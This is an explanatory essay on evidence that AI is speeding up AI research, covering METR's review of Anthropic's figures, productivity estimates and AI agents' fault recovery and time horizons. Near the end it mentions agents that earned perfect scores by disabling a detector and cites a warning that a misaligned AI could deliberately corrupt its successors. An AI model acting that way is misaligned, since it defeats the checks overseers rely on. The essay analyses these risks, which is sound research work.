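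METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for AI models that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The index estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, according to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the group.

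METR compared the rate at which scores rose after October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace after October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

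At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one. The interval in the top row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the next row comes largely from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well, Brinsa reports.

The result also depends on which models are included. *Over eight months of progress in two* looked at Anthropic's index after the company announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the faster period starts with Claude Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, growth more than quadruples, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. A single strong model can produce a steep line over so short a period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone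 could fit a one-time jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace. The newer internal models make that less plausible and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would distort the comparison.

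METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace roughly doubled, from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR called its 80 percent figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

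According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR in an interview that coding a single experiment could once take a day or two, long enough to discourage people from running some experiments. With AI's help, they now test far more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". The measured acceleration therefore comes mainly from people working with AI assistance.

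METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This finding matters because shortages of compute and judgement could stop an intelligence explosion, but outsiders cannot examine METR's reasons. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic efficiency, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

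Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the material could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public can see how widely the index-based estimates vary, but it has to rely on METR's judgement for the 80 percent figure and the absence of bottlenecks.

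### The companies' own figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing the first Claude by hand to copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and then to letting agents edit whole files. By mid-2026, Anthropic reported, agents could run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. Each contributor was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and AI wrote most of it.

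Research judgement is harder to measure than code output. In Anthropic's April comparison, its models' research decisions beat people's 64 percent of the time, which suggests that AI can help with judgement too. But in the same month, Anthropic wrote that the acceleration from Mythos Preview was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". Making a better choice at a given point in a project is also a narrower skill than deciding which projects to start.

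The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding rose a hundredfold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less. The rise shows that OpenAI's staff had begun to give agents a great deal of work. It does not show how much of that work was useful, because an agent that runs for ten hours uses as much compute whether it fails or succeeds.

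### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out in July 2026 what Anthropic's eightfold figure might mean for research. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, such as reading, planning and interpreting results. If AI speeds up only the coding, and both kinds of work matter equally, then

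research output = √(code × other work)

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, each researcher produces √8, or about 2.8 times, as much research.

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between coding and other work. The result hardly depends on that choice, because researchers change how they spend their time.

| σ | Coding speed per hour, relative to before | Share of time now spent coding | Research output per person |
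|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17 percent | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50 percent | 2.83 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95 percent | 3.07 times |

If code is of little use without other work, people who can code faster will shift time to that other work. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would also have freed a lot of time for other work. If code can replace other work, they will spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speedup is enough. An eightfold rise rules out the possibility that code is useless without a matching amount of other work, because code output could then at most double, however fast AI made coding.

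The calculation treats all code as equally valuable. Kwa expects AI to help most with low-stakes code, which lowers the result to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial of programmers, tasks done with AI had somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. If Anthropic's code is similarly padded, by a factor of 1.8, the gain in research falls to about 2.

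Wordiness probably does not explain most of the rise, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level. It reached 5.8 times early the next year and then 8 times. A bigger problem may be that people now produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method as a single sanity check. Such work has some value, but much less per line than code people would have written anyway.

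Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone make each researcher about 2.5 times as productive, though he notes that colleagues at METR disagree. The company as a whole speeds up by less, because research also needs compute. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

overall speed-up = (gain in researchers' output)^0.55 × (gain in compute)^0.45

With the same compute, a 2.5-fold gain per researcher makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR's November figures imply the same contribution from AI, although the two estimates describe different months and both depend on rough guesses. Doubling the pace with the same compute would require each researcher to be about 3.5 times as productive. Linch (2026) similarly argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress by helping with only one input,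 it must have made the research work itself far more than twice as fast.

### Surveys and trials

Asking people how much AI helps them is easier, but it gives much larger numbers. In a March 2026 survey at Anthropic, the median answer was that AI had raised people's output fourfold. In informal emoji polls in October, staff put their gain from the best internal model at about twelvefold on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

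If a twelvefold gain applied to all research work, Greenblatt's rule would imply progress about four times as fast with the same compute, well above METR's estimate. Part of the gap comes from what people mean by their answers. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, "4x" literally means that the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. According to the post, it is very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful. Somebody who finishes one programming task in a quarter of the time may honestly report a fourfold gain without meaning that they do everything four times as fast.

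People can also be wrong about the direction of the effect. METR ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025 in which experienced open-source programmers could use AI on some tasks but not on others. They took about 20 percent longer with AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. Inexperience with the tools explains part of the error. The tools are far better now, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the gap between belief and measurement gives good reason to distrust surveys.

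METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools from August 2025, but many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the people likely to gain most were missing, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and task times meant little when one person was supervising several agents on different tasks. Becker and colleagues concluded that the new data were unreliable and that any speed-up they showed was probably too low.

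Surveys can also be falsely reassuring. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the survey weak evidence for that. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it.

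### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI can speed up research without the speedup becoming self-sustaining. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how far AI research was from the threshold where the help from better models outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They measured capability in ECI points and estimated that, for research to reach that threshold, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

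For the actual gain, they used engineers' reports of their own productivity. If it rose fourfold since the launch of coding agents, while models gained 16 points, the return per point is

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9 percent. In other words, productivity doubled with every eight points, but it would have to double every four or five. Over the same 16 points, the total gain would have to be about tenfold instead of fourfold.

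The estimate assumes that the self-reported fourfold gain is accurate and that a gain for engineers is also a gain for research as a whole. With Kwa's figure of 2.5 instead of four, the return would be about 6 percent. If Greenblatt's rule is right, a fourfold gain for people is only about a twofold gain for the company, and the return is about 5 percent.

On the other hand, the recent return could be higher than the average. Suppose the first eight points raised productivity 1.3-fold and the last eight raised it 3.1-fold. The total would still be fourfold, but the recent return would be about 14 percent, just below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been increasing, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

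The calibration came out seven weeks before METR's assessment. Weak feedback can also produce a doubled pace as long as the company keeps adding chips and people, so a doubled pace doesn't necessarily mean that Cunningham and colleagues set the return too low. These additions keep raising k in the growth equation k × A^r. If k grows at a steady rate and r is below 1, the growth rate of A settles at the growth rate of k divided by 1 − r.

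Suppose k grows at a continuous rate of 0.36 a year and β, the penalty for ideas getting harder to find, is 0.9. Without help from AI, 1 − r is 0.9, so A grows at a rate of 0.36/0.9 = 0.4, or 1.5-fold a year. Feedback from AI with 60 percent of the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration, about the ratio of 9 to 15, would contribute 0.54 and reduce 1 − r to 0.36. A would then grow at a rate of 0.36/0.36 = 1, two and a half times the rate without AI, or 2.7-fold a year. The pace would level off there, and it would fall if the supply of chips and people stopped growing.

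METR's result is therefore compatible with feedback well below the threshold, but also with feedback above it, because comparing two average rates cannot show whether the pace was still rising at the end. Several more readings of the index, preferably with figures for compute and staff, would help to distinguish between these possibilities.

### Objections to the evidence

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer. When METR published its assessment, the company was preparing for what could be the biggest stock-market flotation ever (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), and investors tend to like rapid progress. METR is funded by donations and made its own estimate, but it used data that Anthropic supplied and let Anthropic decide what the public could see. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions might affect its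 future access to companies.

Anthropic does not seem to have exaggerated. In its public risk report in August, it described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Brinsa reports, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that it might plausibly have exceeded that. A company mainly trying to impress investors would probably have published the more exciting version. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also calling for slower progress during METR's visit.

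A more serious limitation is that the index mostly measures tasks with clear goals and answers that a program can check. METR's conclusion covers only "well-specified tasks", and METR considers the link to wider abilities uncertain. The best models also get nearly perfect scores on a growing number of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to see. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found, from METR's tests of public models, that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

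Checkable tasks are still quite informative about the narrow question of whether AI speeds up AI research, because making training code faster is itself a checkable task. Cunningham and colleagues allow that progress might accelerate in this kind of optimisation but not in the broader abilities that the economy needs. In that case, the index would measure the feedback loop correctly but be a misleading guide to how the loop affects everyone else.

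AI progress can also speed up without AI contributing to the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, within METR's earlier period, so the arrival of these models cannot by itself explain a change of pace a year later. But if progress was slow before they appeared, the earlier average would be low, making the later pace look faster by comparison. METR lists an unusually slow earlier period among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

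O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that faster coding only moves the delay to a later stage. Engineers prepare experiments in hours instead of days, but the experiments then wait for chips, power and someone to verify the results. This is a good objection to measuring the speedup by lines of code, but it has less force against METR's main estimate, which is based on finished models and so already includes the time experiments spent waiting. O'Shei's argument is mainly about the future, when the waits may get longer. The material Anthropic removed includes the evidence on bottlenecks that could answer it.

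Experts who accept these facts still disagree about what they mean. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues reported from a workshop that some observers saw companies' growing use of AI as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. A doubled pace, with people still leading the most important work, is consistent with both views. But it is evidence against forecasts of almost no effect, including some by well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

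### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes its two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that automating research caused the acceleration, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

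Anthropic's position changed quickly in 2026. In April it described the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI, and in August as not yet a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful when reasonable analyses of an index range from 1.1 to 2.9.

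In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, thought the company had already met it. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

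The two positions are closer than they look, because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration. They also depend on the baseline, which is a 19-month average in METR's comparison and the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference in the policy. Twice METR's average would fall short of the policy's standard if those 19 months were unusually slow. If AI was already helping by 2025, the average includes some of its effect, and the true acceleration is larger than METR's figure. Neither condition requires the acceleration to continue. A company whose progress doubled in speed once because of AI, and then stayed at the new pace, would meet the threshold.

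## Recovering from faults without people

As long as people work alongside AI, as they still did at Anthropic in 2026, they can step in when a training run crashes or an experiment measures the wrong thing. AI systems that built their successors without people would have to find and repair their own faults in every generation.

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect or a damaging event, such as a bug in the program that prepares training data. An error is the wrong state that the fault produces, such as a dataset in which the bug has made half the documents appear twice. A failure occurs when the system does not deliver what it should, as when the model trained on that dataset is worse than planned. A bug can be in a program for months before it causes an error, and an error may not lead to a failure if something corrects it in time.

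Recovery from the duplicated documents would take five steps:

1. Detect that something is wrong. The model's scores on new text stop improving.
2. Diagnose the cause. A broken chip or a bad training setting could produce the same symptom as bad data.
3. Repair the fault by correcting the program and rebuilding the dataset.
4. Check the repair, for instance by training a small model on the new data.
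5. Resume from a saved version of the model that predates the damage.

The duplicated documents are harder to detect than a crash because they make training less effective without stopping it.

### Methods from older machines

John von Neumann, whose remark about an approaching singularity Ulam recalled, also did early work on fault tolerance. His 1956 paper, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, is about how to build a dependable machine from parts that fail at random. One answer is to run three copies of a part and take the majority result. If each copy is wrong 1 percent of the time and the copies fail independently, at least two are wrong together only 0.03 percent of the time. But the part that counts the votes can fail too, and the result is no more reliable than that part. Von Neumann therefore carried each signal on a bundle of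 wires and repeated the vote across the bundle, so that no single part decided the outcome.

The term "self-healing" comes from a later programme at IBM. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003), Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess argued that computer systems were becoming too complex to manage by hand. They proposed systems that would monitor themselves, analyse problems, plan a response and carry it out, while people set the overall objectives. A self-healing system would detect, diagnose and repair local problems in its own hardware and software.

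The simplest repair is to try again. If an operation fails one time in ten for random reasons, three independent attempts all fail only one time in a thousand. For long jobs, engineers add checkpoints, which are saved copies of the work so far. Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating a lot of work after each fault. In 1974 the computer scientist John Young derived a rule of thumb for the best interval:

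interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × average time between faults)

According to Meta's 2024 account of training its Llama 3 model, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The run would never have finished without checkpoints. Because it could resume from them, the chips spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

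If saving took one minute, a run following Young's rule would save every 19 minutes and lose about a tenth of its time to saving and repeated work. With ten times as many equally reliable chips, faults would come every 19 minutes and the loss would rise to about a third, unless engineers made saving faster. Larger runs therefore need better recovery to stay as efficient.

Almost all of this recovery dealt with interruptions, which are easy to detect. Checkpoints don't help with a fault that nobody has noticed, because each new checkpoint saves the damage along with the progress.

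### Why longer tasks need better recovery

Suppose that a task has n steps, each step goes wrong with probability f, and recovery repairs a share c of the faults. If one unrepaired fault ruins the task, the chance of success is

(1 − f × (1 − c))ⁿ

With a 1 percent fault rate, the results are as follows.

| Faults repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 percent | Under 0.01 percent | Practically zero |
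| 90 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent | Under 0.01 percent |
| 99 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent |

Repairing 90 percent of faults turns a task that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, but a task ten times as long still fails as often as the original did without repair. To keep the same success rate, the rate of unrepaired faults must fall tenfold each time the task becomes ten times longer.

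Repairing even 90 percent of faults is hard. If all five steps of recovery have to work, each must succeed about 98 percent of the time, since 0.98⁵ is about 0.90. To repair 99 percent of faults, each step must succeed about 99.8 percent of the time.

Recovery can also do damage. Suppose that 1 percent of a system's steps are faulty, and that recovery repairs 90 percent of those but also spoils 1 percent of the correct steps. The error rate is then about 1.1 percent, slightly worse than with no recovery. When faults are rare, leaving correct work alone matters as much as repairing bad work.

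### The half-life of an AI agent

Measurements of AI agents show a similar decline in success as tasks get longer. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests agents on more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve relating their success to the time human experts need. A two-hour horizon at 50 percent therefore means that an agent completes about half of the tasks that take human experts two hours. The agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

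A simple explanation for the decline came from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* An agent might have the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate would then fall like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

success rate = 0.5^(t/H)

Here t is the length of the task and H is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50 percent time horizon. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. The 80 percent horizon should be about a third of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth.

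The model fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer adjustable number. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are made up of many subtasks in a row, that failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. But halving either the fault rate or the share of faults left unrepaired doubles H, so a longer horizon does not by itself show better recovery.

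The gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons has been wider than the half-life model predicts, and in these examples it grew.

| | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | H | 0.32 H | 3.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026, first estimate | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 14 |

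The GPT-5 figures are METR's, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*. The first estimate for Opus 4.6 was revised after METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026. Two days after the correction, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. So the ratio of 14 is only a rough guide.

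By May the best models were too capable for the test to measure well, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models could now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. The growth rate is better established than the lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3.

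### A failure rate that seems to fall

By February 2026 Ord had given up the constant failure rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits the change to an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added one number, k, to the model:

success rate = 0.5^((t/H)^k)

If k is 1, this is the half-life model. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values clustered around 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people. For agents and people with the same 50 percent horizon, these values imply the following success rates.

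| Length of task | Half-life model | AI agents, k = 0.6 | People, k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93 percent | 84 percent | 74 percent |
| Equal to the horizon | 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Twice the horizon | 25 percent | 35 percent | 41 percent |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1 percent | 6 percent | 20 percent |

People do worse than the agents on short tasks and better on very long ones. High reliability also looks further away on these numbers. An agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50 percent would have a 99 percent horizon of about ten minutes under the half-life model, but less than 40 seconds with k at 0.6. METR's usual curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99 percent horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at 99 percent, the reliability much useful work requires, are deeply uncertain. METR does not publish them because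 it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a falling failure-rate curve cannot show whether the rate falls within a task. The same pattern appears if every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are harder than others. A falling curve therefore does not establish that agents that survive the early stages have learned from their mistakes.

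If half of all tasks carry a 0.5 percent risk of failure per minute and the other half carry a 5 percent risk, agents complete 77 percent of ten-minute tasks. At a constant average failure rate, they would complete 22 percent of one-hour tasks, but they complete 39 percent, almost all from the easier half. The average failure rate falls over time even though no agent gets better at any task as it goes along.

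METR's data contain a lot of this variation. Among tasks close to GPT-5's 50 percent horizon, the agent solved about a third every time and failed another third every time. Zhao cites a result that, across all of METR's data, 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs had the same outcome on every run, compared with about 60 percent if the runs had been independent.

This limits what retries can achieve. If each attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 87.5 percent of the time. But if an agent always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third and has an even chance on the rest, three attempts raise its success rate only from 50 to 62.5 percent, and further attempts can never raise it above two-thirds.

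Tasks do not get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

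Real work is also messier than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80 percent horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures for work inside AI companies. The extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. In one comparison, for September 2026, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, while the figure for OpenAI works out to about 12 minutes. Naam discusses the objection that some real requests may be impossible, which would lower the internal figures. But we would expect part of the gap if agents often make mistakes that no program can detect.

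### Correcting mistakes and being thrown by them

Early direct tests of self-correction had poor results. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 answer school mathematics problems, then review and revise its answers without being told which were wrong. Its accuracy fell from 95.5 to 91.5 percent after one review and to 89 percent after a second, because it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Models could use reliable outside feedback well, but they judged their own reasoning poorly.

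Mistakes can also cause further mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a simple plan, asked them to keep a running total over many turns, and inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. Models made more new errors when their history contained more errors, and this happened with larger models too. Reasoning models largely avoided this.

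Even reasoning models can find the same steps harder when they are part of a longer task. Zhao gave the open model Qwen3-8B a starting digit and lists of numbers, and asked it to repeatedly multiply by one number and add another, so that each step depended on the one before. The model did 100 problems eight times each, both as a 24-step task and as the first half of a 48-step task. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task, but in only 573 of the long one.

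The effect also appeared in three further experiments. One used a second model, gpt-oss-20b, whose success rate on the shared steps dropped by 31.5 percentage points. The largest cause was the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The models were small and the task was artificial, but the results contradict the half-life model's assumption that a long task is as hard as the short ones that make it up. In the same experiments, the failure rate rose in the second half of the long task.

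Repairing a real computer system also requires diagnosing the fault. In *OpenRCA* (2025), Xu and colleagues gave AI models the records of 335 failures in three business software systems and asked for the cause of each. The best model, Claude 3.5, identified the cause in 11 percent of cases, even with an agent designed for the task. That model is now several generations old. In the more recent case involving Anthropic's training jobs, Claude diagnosed and repaired a fault, but an engineer had pointed it to the problem, so the case doesn't show that Claude can detect faults itself.

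### A million steps without an error

If long tasks confuse a model, one remedy is to give it only short ones. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. Leading models had managed five or six disks but failed almost completely beyond that.

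The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, and gave each copy a single move. Each copy received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the system collected answers until one led by three votes. It threw away any answer that was very long or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model was confused. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

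The mathematics explains why so few votes were enough. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers agree, which is the worst case, the right answer reaches a lead of k votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At a 1 percent error rate, a lead of three votes gives a 34 percent chance of completing all the moves without an error. A lead of four raises this to 99 percent. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, though every vote adds to the running cost.

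The task has to be split finely. If each copy made 100 moves at a time at the same error rate, only 37 percent of its answers would be completely correct, and the system would need far more answers to find a winner. Each step also has to be small enough that the right answer is the most likely one, because voting will select the wrong answer on any step where the model usually makes the same mistake. Even one such step in every 100,000 would make success at 20 disks almost impossible, however large the required lead.

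Meyerson and colleagues found that some errors clustered. One step took 18 rounds of voting. The first two votes were wrong on more steps when the software tried to repair badly formatted answers than when it discarded them. Discarding them mattered less for the average error rate than for keeping the remaining errors independent.

The experiment is strong evidence that unreliable parts can carry out a very long plan reliably. People supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, so it did not test whether AI can make the plan. In AI research, the steps can seldom be listed in advance. METR describes a typical task of many hours as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. Two good solutions to a research problem also rarely match word for word, which makes votes harder to count.

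### Faults that every copy shares

Copies of one AI system have the same training and blind spots. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* describes how three of Waymo's driverless cars entered the same construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco in November 2026. If each car had an independent 1 percent chance of misreading a closure, all three would misread the same one once in a million times. If identical software reacts the same way to the same cones, the chance could be close to one in a hundred. Von Neumann's assumption that failures are independent does not hold, so extra copies add little protection.

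Waymo cars had also driven into construction zones in May. California then imposed restrictions, and Waymo took corrective action, including a recall of nearly 4,000 vehicles in June. The fault still recurred, so whatever checks Waymo made had not established that the repair worked in every closure the cars would meet.

People outside the system then stopped it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways effective November 11, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo itself paused freeway driving nationwide. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The freeway halt in California was the second that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways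 After A Series Of Incidents*).

When a human driver misreads a road closure, the problem is local, but a software fault affects a whole self-driving fleet at once, so the safe response may be to stop every car. An AI company that relied on a million copies of one model for its research might also have to stop every copy if it found a serious fault in the model, and it would have no unaffected staff to continue the work.

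### Faults that look like success

The recovery cycle depends on its checks, and a flawed check can do more harm as the search for improvements widens, because there are more bad ideas for it to let through. Suppose a check accepts every good result and 5 percent of the bad ones. If 80 percent of the results are good, only about 1 percent of those it accepts are bad. But if AI agents try thousands of ideas and only 1 percent are improvements, about 83 percent of the ideas the same check accepts are bad.

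AI systems that work alone would also have to write new checks as old ones stop working. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations of AI, but METR's staff judged none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judging quality, and a program can't look up the answer.

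A wrong goal is harder still to detect. A system can return to its intended course only if it has a correct account of what was intended. If the goal is wrong but looks right, as with the agents that gained perfect scores by disabling a detector, the system will record success and won't attempt a repair. Better recovery can make the outcome worse, because an agent that overcomes every obstacle will pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

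Faults can also pass from one model to the next, for example through training data that the older model wrote. Suppose that each generation adds two hidden faults, then finds and removes half of all the faults present. The number left settles at two. If each generation removes only a tenth, the number settles at 18. If it finds none, the faults accumulate without limit. This assumes that inherited faults do not make a model worse at finding faults. If they do, the share removed will fall over time and the number may never settle.

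Deliberate damage would not follow this pattern, because the system doing the repairs would be protecting the fault. Ord warns in a paper for Forethought that recursive self-improvement could give a single AI with the wrong goals a chance to deliberately corrupt all later systems. Restoring a checkpoint would help only if a clean one still existed and something uncorrupted could recognise it.

When a chip breaks, software can restart the job on another one, but somebody has to replace the broken chip. Meta attributed 59 percent of Llama 3's unexpected interruptions, or about 246 in 54 days, to problems with its AI chips. If half of those chips had needed replacing, the cluster would have lost about 5 percent of its chips a year. At that rate, about 60 percent would still work after a decade without replacements. So a data centre might keep running for years without chip repairs, but with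 less compute every year, and only if its cooling and power equipment lasted too.

### How far recovery could improve

The best argument for recovery starts with the trend in time horizons. Under the half-life model, an agent's 99 percent horizon reaches a given length about six doublings after its 50 percent horizon does. Ord put this lag at about four years when horizons were doubling every seven months. If the trend continued at the November rate of 3.6 months per doubling and applied equally to high success rates, the lag would be less than two years, or about three years with k at 0.6. METR expects a similar trend at higher reliability because the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates.

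Agents also seem to have become better at changing course. METR's original 2025 study found that an early version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 failed runs, compared with 2 of 32 for o1, a later reasoning model. But o1 stopped too early in 16 runs, twice as many as GPT-4, either giving up or handing in its work without checking that the job was done.

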